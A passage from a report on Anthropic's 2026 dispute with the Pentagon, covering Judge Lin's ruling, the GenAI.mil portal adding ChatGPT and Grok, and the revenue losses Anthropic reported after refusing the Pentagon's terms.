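It is also unclear how complete the break was. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. Amodei met senior White House officials on 17 April to discuss working together, and Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying the model. Lin noted that the government was still discussing Mythos with the company in late August, which she thought was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

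None of these talks is known to have changed the terms for military use. Anthropic was still pursuing its rehearing in late November, which suggests the two sides had not settled.

### ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil

On 31 August, four days after Lin's ruling, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, where Google's Gemini had been available since December 2025. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that officials had planned to include Claude as well until the dispute. The platform is open to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. A July headline in Nextgov put the number of users at almost 1.7 million.

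This was separate from the classified agreements of 1 May, because GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT is meant for paperwork in planning, policy, logistics and administration, such as filling out travel forms.

Some staff still preferred the AI tools they used at home. One official told Vincent that a private Claude subscription could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil's lack of features such as AI agents and access to an email inbox, so the example doesn't really compare Claude with its replacements.

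### What refusal cost and acceptance brought

In its largest estimate of its losses, Anthropic told Lin that if all the government's measures stood, it would lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Reuters, citing Anthropic, wrote that the designation "has cost" the company billions, but the estimate in Lin's ruling was a forecast that assumed a complete ban, which she blocked within a month.

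The documented losses are smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

Sources conflict on what happened to Anthropic's government contracts, including the July 2025 agreement. The Clearinghouse states that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company. But government lawyers argued before Lin that Anthropic had suffered little harm, since it had not yet lost its federal contracts and its revenue and valuation were rising. Lin gave these arguments little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since March.

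The companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms gained access to a very large group of users and took over the classified work that Claude had been doing. Their revenue from this is not public. The Pentagon gave no contract values when it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, and the 2025 agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI had the same $200 million ceiling as Anthropic's.
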